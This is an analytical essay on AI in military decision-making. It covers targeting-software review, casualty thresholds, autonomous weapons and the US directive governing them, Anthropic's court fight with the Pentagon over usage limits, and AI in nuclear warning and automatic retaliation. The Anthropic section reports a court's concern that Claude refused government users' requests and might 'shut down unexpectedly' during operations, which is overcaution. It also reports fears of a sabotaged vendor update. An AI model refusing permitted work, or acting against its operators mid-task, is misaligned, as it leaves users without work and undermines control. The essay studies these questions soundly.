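A review would rarely end in a ban, because there is nearly always some lawful way to use a program that ranks buildings. The review would be valuable for the conditions it attached, such as requiring a second source for every nomination or limiting the number of cases per reviewer. Buchan warns that a system's compliance with the law may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain its test results, so good results alone are not enough.

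Reviewers would also have to decide when a system needs a new review. Buchan would require one after a material change. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) proposes a similar standard, taken from cyber warfare, under which significant changes call for a new review and minor ones do not. This standard is hard to apply to targeting software. Lowering Lavender's threshold ought to count as a significant change, but a reviewer who examined only software updates would miss it.

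### Casualty thresholds and proportionality

Armed forces have sometimes used numbers to manage judgements about proportionality. One example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needs a superior's approval. American forces used such values in the war against Islamic State, but the Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018. Abraham's sources described a similar practice in Gaza.

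Formally, the threshold for expected civilian deaths determines only who may approve an attack. If the threshold is ten, an attack expected to kill nine civilians could still be unlawful if the target is one junior fighter. An attack expected to kill twelve could be lawful if it destroys a missile battery about to fire on a city. Dorsey fears that officers will treat the threshold as the test of whether an attack is lawful, and that software will strengthen this habit by quickly giving them estimates that look precise.

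Part of the danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure seen. If a program estimates nine deaths and the commander then learns that two families have moved in next door, the commander may raise the estimate to eleven instead of working it out again. Dorsey argues in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) that relying too heavily on computational models could make civilian harm seem normal.

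Thresholds still have a reasonable purpose. They make staff estimate civilian deaths, and a low threshold sends difficult cases to more senior people. A threshold of zero would send them every attack in which staff expected a civilian to die.

A limit on expected civilian deaths per attack does not limit the total. If software proposes 200 attacks that would each kill an expected nine civilians, and nine is within the limit, commanders can approve all of them without asking a superior, although the expected total is 1,800 deaths. A daily or district cap would bring that total to someone's attention.

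### Who answers for a wrong recommendation?

A state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. Holding an individual responsible is harder, because a criminal court usually has to establish what the accused knew or intended. An officer who sincerely believed that the software had correctly identified a military target did not intend to attack civilians.

Blanchard and Bruun describe two further obstacles. Investigators may be unable to work out why the software produced a particular output, and many people may have contributed to it. A wrong nomination could result from a clerk's outdated entry, an engineer's choice of training pictures, a commander's threshold and a reviewer's haste combined, and perhaps none of these would look like the cause.

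Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. This would give investigators a place to start, but an officer with 18 seconds per case would still have only 18 seconds. In the example with 10,000 nominations, the record should also name whoever chose to send them all to five reviewers and whoever accepted a tool with a 10 percent error rate, because they had more time to think than the reviewers did.

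Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. Reviewing 10,000 nominated targets for three minutes each at three stages would take 1,500 hours, or 150 ten-hour shifts. The rule would therefore limit how many targets an army could process, which may be its main benefit.

### What software can add to a decision

These criticisms are about software taking judgement away from people, but it can also give them more information to judge with. Joseph Votel, a retired US Army general, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people. A reviewer who sees a phone intercept, last week's satellite image and a map of nearby schools on one screen may make a better decision than one who has to request each from a different office. Blanchard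 and Bruun note that maps of critical infrastructure, for example, could improve estimates of civilian harm. Even Dorsey accepts that these tools can sometimes help protect civilians by preventing breaches of the law.

Software can also free time for difficult cases. Suppose the five reviewers have 1,000 nominations and the software sorts 900 of them as simple. If they spend two minutes on each of those, they have 1,200 minutes left for the other 100, or 12 minutes each instead of three. Georgetown University's CSET studied two comparable cases, the resupply of ammunition and the planning of air missions, and concluded that decision support could make both faster with fewer people while maintaining quality and human judgement. Neither case involved approving targets, where a mistake is harder to reverse.

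The benefit depends on sorting the cases correctly. The school in Minab might well have been classed as a simple case, because the database had listed it as a military site for years. The benefit also disappears if commanders use the time they save to demand more targets. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the promise of fewer human errors with reports from Gaza, and warns that speeding up the targeting cycle with software encourages people to rely on unverified output.

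Human Rights Watch wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have put safeguards in place. A ban would prevent the harm described above, but it could also remove some protection for civilians, depending on how states interpreted "basis". They would presumably still allow a program that only warns of a school next to a target, but they might not allow one that both finds the target and spots the school.

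### How to tell advice from decision

An armed force could find out which of these effects dominates in its own headquarters. In an exercise, staff could add nominations they know are wrong, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. Running the exercise at three minutes per case and again at 18 seconds would replace the assumed catch rates of 80 and 50 percent with measured ones.

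The overall rejection rate would not be enough to show whether reviewers are telling correct nominations from wrong ones. Reviewers who reject 5 percent of each are not distinguishing between them, even though they appear to be exercising independent judgement. If they rejected 5 percent of the correct nominations and 80 percent of the wrong ones, the difference would show that they were telling them apart.

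A more direct test would give two similar groups of officers the same evidence but opposite recommendations. The recommendation is in effect the decision if the officers' approvals follow it whatever the evidence shows, and advice if their approvals follow the evidence. A third group could work without the software to show whether the software improves on the method it replaced.

Nobody should plant false targets in a live operation, so wartime evidence has to come from logs of what reviewers consulted and rejected. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to keep the written reasoning that models produce, which would help auditors. But a readable explanation may not match how the model reached its answer, so they suggest that the Pentagon could require "faithful" reasoning when it buys these systems.

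Freedom to refuse is the hardest condition to measure, because logs do not record the refusals that officers considered but decided against. Investigators could instead check whether superiors overruled the refusals that did occur, whether the next performance assessments of the officers who refused suffered, and how often those officers turned out to be right.

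## Which weapons choose and attack targets without a further human order?

An officer who reviews a targeting tool's nominations can refuse any one of them. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon makes the last human decision before anyone knows exactly what it will hit, and can control the attack only by limiting what the weapon searches for, where it searches and for how long.

Suppose a truck carrying a loaded rocket launcher has left the grain warehouse and disappeared along the river road. The enemy is jamming radio links, so the commander sends a drone that can search by itself. An operator enters a ten-kilometre stretch of road, a time limit of 30 minutes and a type of target, then launches the drone. As it flies along the road, its software scores how closely each vehicle on camera matches the target profile. If a score passes a threshold that someone set in advance, say 0.9,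 the drone dives at the vehicle. If none does, it flies home or crashes in an empty field.

A target profile can include only what a sensor can measure. The landmine has the simplest profile, a certain weight on a pressure plate. Other weapons react to a radar signal, a speed and direction of flight, a patch of heat or, as here, a pattern that a classifier has learned from pictures. A camera records only a vehicle's shape, and it takes judgement to decide whether the vehicle is an enemy rocket launcher. A launcher that friendly troops have captured has the same shape, and so does one whose crew are surrendering.

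The operator knows the area, the time limit, the target profile and whatever intelligence the staff had at launch. Without a radio link, the operator does not know which vehicle the drone will attack, when, or who will be nearby. If a bus breaks down beside the targeted launcher ten minutes after take-off, the attack may become disproportionate, but nobody can reconsider it.

A wider search also gives the software more chances to be wrong. Suppose it mistakes 1 percent of civilian trucks for launchers. If the drone passes 10 trucks before it reaches the real launcher, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If it passes 40, the chance is about 33 percent. This assumes the errors are independent. If all the trucks are the same unfamiliar model, the software may misidentify every one.

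### From ships' guns to drones that hunt vehicles

Wood and colleagues divide autonomous weapons into those that guide themselves only over the last stretch, those that are autonomous throughout an engagement, and swarms that act together. For judging risk, the narrowness of a weapon's task is more useful than these categories, because the second can include both a ship's gun and a drone that hunts trucks.

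Ship and base defences have the narrowest task, since few civilian objects behave like an incoming missile. The US Navy has used one of these defences, the radar-guided Phalanx gun, since 1980. Its crew switches it to automatic without knowing which object will set it off. Phalanx's autonomous operation is well documented, partly because its accidents are public. In the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate Jarrett's Phalanx fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile, and four rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

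Radar-hunting loitering munitions search a wider area, circling until they find a target and then diving into it. Israel's Harpy detects radio signals that match a library of air-defence radars. The people who launch it may know only that such radars are probably somewhere in the area. Few civilians operate air-defence radars, so the Harpy is fairly unlikely to select a civilian target, but the signal doesn't show whether there is a house next to the radar. The manufacturer advertises the Harpy as autonomous, but there is much less public evidence of what it has hit in war. Reports about it are also easy to confuse with those about the Harop, a related weapon with a camera that lets an operator choose the target and call off the attack.

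Drones that can finish an attack after losing the link to their pilot are now common in Ukraine. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software follows that patch of the image until impact. The link often fails when the drone drops low, where hills and buildings block the signal and jammers are close. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module that takes over for roughly the last 500 metres. The evidence for this kind of autonomy is strong, since several companies sell it and both armies use it.

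In these attacks a person has already chosen the target, which leaves little for the software to determine. But if the software's lock shifts from one truck to the truck beside it, the software has in effect selected the new target, although nobody designed it to.

Weapons that search for vehicles or people have the broadest task, but the evidence that they attack without a further human order is the weakest. In the best-known case, the UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020 with drones and with "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Turkish Kargu-2. The panel wrote that these weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity."

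The panel described what the weapons could do, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 was in its autonomous mode during an attack or that one killed anybody. Many newspapers nevertheless reported the episode as the first time a machine had hunted down people by itself. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone attacks only after an operator gives the command. STM had an interest in saying so, but the panel published no flight log or other record that contradicts the company's claim.

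Claims from Ukraine have the same gap. In October 2023 the company behind the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and that Ukrainian forces had used it without human oversight on a small scale. This is a direct admission, but the company had a product to sell. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and select targets by itself, and described the Nvidia computer inside it. Examining a captured drone can establish that its hardware is powerful enough for this, but not whether a Russian operator had already picked the target.

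Accounts from 2026, including those of the Ukrainian drone companies that Livingstone interviewed, mostly describe people choosing the targets. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, called the weapons used in Ukraine "partially autonomous" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (2026). These accounts do not rule out exceptions, and switching a drone from human to automatic target selection may only require changing a software setting. Some drones have therefore probably chosen their own targets in this war, but the public record does not show how many, or how often they chose wrongly.

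### Jamming, error and the selection of people

The military case for autonomy depends heavily on jamming. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to restrict these weapons, accepts that the best operational reason for them is lost communications, since a remotely controlled drone is useless without a link. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, the number of drones needed per hit falls from nearly seven to 1.3. Civilians also benefit if fewer drones crash in unintended places.

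Those figures measure whether drones reach the targets they are sent to attack, not how well software chooses targets. Both sides in Ukraine also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block, so a pilot can keep flying the drone by its camera. The cable snags and limits the range, so there is still a case for autonomy on long flights, but these drones weaken the claim that an army must choose between autonomy and a useless drone.

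A second argument is that software could be more precise than soldiers, since it doesn't panic or take revenge. This is plausible for a narrow task in familiar conditions. However, a more accurate strike does little good if the classifier has mistaken a school bus for a legitimate target.

Critics reply that the classifier will often make unpredictable errors in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Americans for Responsible Innovation says, for example, that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly over Germany or Russia. The group contrasts such models with older systems such as Aegis and Patriot, which follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace their errors.

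Supporters can fairly answer that armies should test the weapon where they plan to use it and forbid its use elsewhere, and that fixed rules did not save the Missouri. But an enemy has every reason to use netting, paint and decoys to create conditions the tests did not cover. Tests against undisguised vehicles will therefore overstate how well the weapon works in war, and the error will grow as the enemy learns what fools it.

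The debate about accountability concerns errors that no one foresaw. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that waging war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for deaths, and that no one can be when a sufficiently autonomous weapon causes them. He reasoned that the programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, the commander could not predict its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

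The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for activating the weapon. If the operator on the river road had set a time limit of six hours instead of 30 minutes, or had known that the software confused launchers with timber lorries, a court could treat the attack as reckless without knowing exactly what happened inside the classifier. This reply covers many realistic cases, but not the mistakes that remain after careful testing and limits. Ordinary weapons cause some of those mistakes too, as when an otherwise well-made shell has a faulty fuse. The gap in responsibility is therefore narrower than Sparrow suggested, and it widens as the commander gives the weapon a larger area and more time.

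Others would object to these weapons even if they never made mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have power over life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. On this view, a person deserves to have another person consider whether to kill them, and matching a body to a profile does not count as considering it.

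Artillery shells have killed people for centuries without anyone considering each victim individually. An artillery officer chooses where and when a shell will land, knowing what is there, but roughly the same is true of someone who sends a drone to search a trench for ten minutes. If dignity requires individual consideration, it rules out much of ordinary warfare. Some autonomous weapons would meet the weaker requirement that a person take responsibility for the attack.

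A more practical objection to profiles of people, and one that is harder to answer, is that the shape and body heat a sensor detects reveal very little about whether an attack would be lawful. The law of war forbids attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a farmer with a rifle may not be a soldier. These distinctions depend on what a person is doing and intends. A tank, by contrast, is a military object whatever its crew intends, and an air-defence radar almost always is. This is a good reason to treat people differently from equipment, even for readers who find the argument from dignity unconvincing.

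### The American rule

Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target, and requires senior officials to approve some of them. It does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The 2023 text counts a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

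Weapons with similar sensors can differ in autonomy. The American HARM missile homes in on radar signals, as Harpy does, but it is semi-autonomous because a pilot normally fires it at a particular radar and it arrives within minutes. Harpy can spend hours looking for a radar that nobody has located.

Both kinds of weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ..." In a 2018 paper for UN talks in Geneva, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that a person can exercise this judgement beforehand, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. Someone who sends a drone to search ten kilometres of road for 30 minutes could therefore meet the standard without seeing the target. This flexibility helps the rule cover both missile defences and loitering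 munitions, but it makes a breach hard to identify.

Developers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from the operator.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins. A similar group of three must approve them again before soldiers receive them. The table applies the 2023 rules to the types above, as if the United States owned them all.

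| Weapon | Target profile | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Small, fast object approaching the ship | Autonomous, with a supervisor | Exempt: it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack |
| Harpy | Signals of air-defence radars | Autonomous | Required |
| Drone that follows a marked vehicle after losing its link | The part of the image that the pilot marked | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
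| Drone that searches for vehicles | Learned images of military vehicles | Autonomous | Required |
| Sentry gun that fires at people by itself | Human shape, heat or movement | Autonomous | Required, even for defending a base |

Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from attacks by equipment are also exempt from the senior review, as are weapons that attack equipment by non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need, which is when pressure to skip tests is likely to be greatest.

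The directive is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, and even small changes could have large effects. For example, if the new version classified a drone as semi-autonomous whenever an operator had chosen the type of vehicle to attack, the hunting drone in the table would no longer need a review.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exemptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Because the minimum would be set in law, the Pentagon could not quietly change it. Five seconds might be enough to notice a school bus, but it is less than the 7 or 10 seconds that participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study had to identify one aircraft, and far too little to consult a second source. The group also wants makers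 to document training data and known failures before they win a contract, which would probably do more to prevent bad attacks than the time limit.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

A company that supplies AI can set its own limits in the contract. Anthropic's attempt to keep two such limits led to lawsuits in two federal courts. Much of the public record comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic.

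American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

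Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" could include using Claude in them. Anthropic's clause would have forbidden that, even if senior Pentagon officials had approved the weapon.

Anthropic's public case was mainly about reliability. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but wrote that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability. On that reasoning, the limit should disappear once the models are reliable enough. The company argued less conditionally in court, where it also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values.

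Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on February 24 that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier may decline the government's business but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations." Unlike a president who fights a war badly, a company's chief executive cannot be voted out.

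Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, that would be a poor arrangement for a commander under attack. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of its technology during an operation. According to Lin, it is undisputed that Amodei later confirmed the company did not object to that use, and nothing in the record showed Anthropic seeking any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

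These arguments would justify choosing another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with the move, but the government went further. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on March 3 he labelled it a supply chain risk. Congress created that label in 2010 for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on sensitive military systems. Days earlier Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

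Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that Michael had emailed the company on March 4, a day after the formal designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She also examined whether Anthropic could interfere with a military operation. According to evidence the government did not rebut, the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Its usage limits were only written terms. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but the government later relied on the risk that Anthropic would supply a sabotaged update.

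A month later, on September 25, the government won the other case. A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under a separate 2018 law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions about regulation. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the judges' concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

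That is a better argument than the claim about a remote switch, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests could refuse one in the middle of an operation without anyone at Anthropic intervening. It is less clear how likely this is with the military version. Lin describes only one refusal in detail. It came from the ordinary commercial model, which a public health agency was using in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix it.

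The worry about unpredictability also supports part of Anthropic's case. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said there was still a concern "that the model is still unpredictable," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If a model is too unpredictable to trust in a military information system, it is also too unpredictable to select people to kill. The majority did not have to resolve this, because it held that the president and the defense secretary were responsible for weighing such risks. Neither court ruled on whether Claude, or any other model, is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

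The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand for now. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the order against contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but the 2018 law still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. A win for Anthropic may come too late to matter much to the military. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*,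 reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work.

Anthropic's clause on fully autonomous weapons would have covered only a small part of the chain of decision, even if the company had kept it. Amodei defined these weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely", which is narrower than the Pentagon's definition because it seems to leave out weapons that a person supervises. The clause also did not apply to software that helps people find targets, which is how the military reportedly used Claude in the Iran war. The contract would therefore have allowed an officer to approve a nominated target every 18 seconds.

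One developer's limit also has little effect on weapons if its competitors will supply the same thing without it. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Companies that might want similar limits now have to consider the consequences of insisting on them. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument, in its request for a rehearing, that American firms risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the September ruling stands.

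## What part could AI play in authorising retaliation?

A drone that hits the wrong truck does so in a war that people have already decided to fight. If a country comes under nuclear attack, its leaders may have to decide whether to retaliate before the first warhead lands. The American president makes that decision alone, as Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) explains. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase terminal, and the missile forces need codes from at least two of them, according to Ryabikhin's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019). (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications.)

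### From the sensor to the launch order

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and a submarine-launched one about 15, according to *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) by Lowther and McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence. Much of that time is spent detecting and checking the launch, reaching the president and getting an order to the crews. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that a president may have six minutes at most to decide. Their follow-up, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), cites a figure of less than ten minutes.

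| Step | What happens | Where software comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missiles | Algorithms separate rocket exhaust from other heat; machine learning could improve this |
| Attack assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack, and by whom | Russia generates its warning messages automatically; AI could combine the data |
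| Advice to the leader | Commanders brief the leader, probably by phone | AI could summarise the situation and estimate what the enemy will do next |
| Options | The leader chooses among responses | Algorithms could match a prepared response to the attack, or devise new ones |
| Order | The leader authorises one | Software would do this only in a system of automatic retaliation |
| Transmission | The order reaches the missiles | Russia's newer systems can send it straight to the launchers |

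When a satellite detects a launch, American officers check the detection against radar. The two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, so whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, and an earlier warning would give leaders more time. The usual objection is that nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train it on. Lowther and McGiffin reply that existing sensors collect plenty of data for narrow tasks such as recognising a missile's heat. They are right about that task, because countries often test missiles and launch space rockets, but software cannot learn from those launches how to tell when a launch is the start of a war.

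Russia's designers wanted as much automation as possible in the messages that report an attack. They had planned to give operators of the early-warning satellites a visual channel to help evaluate what the satellites detected, but later eliminated it. According to Ryabikhin, they reasoned that highly qualified professionals write and repeatedly verify the algorithm, while an operator has less training and emotion may affect their judgement.

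Software can also distort the assessment of a threat long before any alarm. In the early 1980s, a Soviet computer program, VRYAN, estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) recount in *Out of the Loop* that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

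Less is public about AI's role in providing advice and options. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped to interpret large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Kimball, the director of the Washington-based Arms Control Association, quotes him. The command also does conventional work, so the statement does not establish that AI has a role in warning the president. Kimball expects that leaders could one day receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms during an attack.

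At the last step, Russia's newer equipment can send orders directly to missile launchers and change the targets of some missiles in flight. This saves time but may leave fewer people able to question a mistaken order.

Conventional and cyber retaliation would be easier to automate. A radar can trace an incoming shell back to the gun that fired it, and software could then order return fire without waiting for an officer. Edward Snowden, the former National Security Agency contractor, said in 2014 that the agency was working on MonsterMind, a program that could strike back at hackers automatically. He objected that hackers disguise where an attack comes from, so the program might hit a bystander. A mistaken strike on a network that also served nuclear forces could have nuclear consequences. Kimball warns of this danger because the Pentagon plans to integrate its conventional and nuclear command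 systems.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an excellent warning system will mostly raise false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is one in a million, that the system detects 99.9 percent of attacks, and that it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099,

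or about 1 percent. In a million days there would be one attack and about 100 false alarms. An officer who knows only that the system is "99.9 percent accurate" could easily believe the opposite.

Detecting every attack instead of 99.9 percent would hardly change the result. Cutting false alarms to one day in 100,000 would raise the chance that an alarm is genuine to about 9 percent. If a second sensor of the same quality were added and its errors were independent of the first one's, an alarm from both would be genuine about 99 percent of the time. But if the second sensor repeated one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the figure would fall to about 9 percent. Several algorithms reading the same satellite data are likely to share errors, so they are a much weaker safeguard than a satellite and a radar.

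The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. In a crisis where the daily chance is one in 1,000, the same alarm from a single sensor would be genuine about 91 percent of the time. Leaders are right to take alarms more seriously in a crisis, but doing so relies on their estimate of the enemy's intentions, which a program like VRYAN can inflate. Even a 1 percent chance that warheads are on the way justifies waking the president and moving bomber crews to their aircraft, but it does not justify a launch.

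On November 9, 1979, screens at American command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, learned that they had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. On June 3, 1980, screens again showed missiles on the way, but the numbers kept changing and differed from one command post to another. Bomber crews started their engines before officers concluded the attack was not real. A faulty computer chip had been putting 2s in place of zeros in messages about the number of missiles.

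The Soviet false alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a new satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the alert was a computer error and did not pass it up the chain as an attack. He later said he had expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

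In each case people used information that the alarm did not contain. The Americans checked the sensors or noticed that the screens disagreed, and Petrov thought about how a war would begin. Engineers could build some of these checks into software today, and a program that required radar confirmation would not have raised the alarm in 1983. But engineers know which checks to add partly because people caught the earlier faults, and they can't write a rule for a fault that nobody has imagined.

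These stories also make human judgement look a little more reliable than it is. People let training data into a live system, and Petrov's reasoning would have failed if the United States had begun with a small attack. In 1995 nobody stopped a false alarm caused by a Norwegian research rocket from reaching Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. The Russians realised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for deciding on a response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*. The next officer may not doubt the screen as Petrov did, because the satellite system was new in 1983 and operators tend to become less sceptical of a system that has worked well for years.

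### What is known about Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a partly automated retaliation system called Perimeter, nicknamed "Dead Hand". It was meant to launch the surviving missiles if an American attack had killed the leadership and destroyed the normal command system. Russia's defence ministry dates its introduction to 1986, according to Ryabikhin, and the commander of the missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still in operation.

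The most detailed public account of how Perimeter works is a 2009 *Wired* article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, which Isegoria's blog post *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes in part. Perimeter lies dormant until a senior official switches it on in a crisis. It then uses seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detects one, it checks whether its links to the leadership still work. If they don't, it passes launch authority to one person in a protected bunker, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also recounts. Special command missiles would carry any order to fire, broadcasting it in flight to silos and submarines.

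On this account, Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, but in a very weak position. The officer in the bunker would have nobody to consult and no evidence beyond the sensor readings and the loss of communications. The main protection against a false alarm would be that the system waits for an explosion, which is much harder to mistake than a heat signature detected by satellite.

Other descriptions leave the officer out. Lowther and McGiffin write that if Perimeter loses contact with the leadership, it launches the command missiles. In 2019 they quoted a book saying that once leaders had given the order, the system was "ultrafast and automated". Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed claims that Perimeter's core is artificial intelligence software, but stresses that its capabilities are officially unknown. The checks Thompson describes need only a few written rules. Nobody outside Russia can say with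 confidence whether a person still has to approve the launch.

Perimeter may have made nuclear war less likely in one respect. Leaders who believe that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so they can wait to see whether missiles arrive. The Soviet Union kept the system secret for many years, which suggests that reassuring its own leaders mattered more than frightening the Americans.

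### The case for an automatic response

Lowther and McGiffin want the United States to build something more ambitious. They argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are shrinking the time for a decision so much that an enemy might hope to destroy the American command system before the president could respond. They found drawbacks in the three options they considered: making American forces better able to survive a first strike, attacking first when intelligence indicates an imminent attack, and threatening adversaries with equally fast weapons.

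In the 2024 version of their plan, a newly elected president would review possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response chosen for the most similar one. In automatic mode, it would select the response in the same way and authorise the launch itself. A president could switch the system to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary.

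They make a good point about preparation when they write that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face this decision for the first time with minutes to make it. A choice made calmly in advance with experts could well be better. But this supports rehearsing, and at most manual mode. In automatic mode the president could not consider anything left out of the scenarios, such as a phone call from Moscow admitting to an accidental launch.

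Lowther and McGiffin say their system would avoid giving AI decision-making authority, because the president would already have chosen the responses. But the system would still judge whether an attack was happening. If a president left it on automatic for a 13-day crisis and it had a one in 10,000 chance of raising a false alarm each day, the chance of an accidental nuclear launch would be about one in 770.

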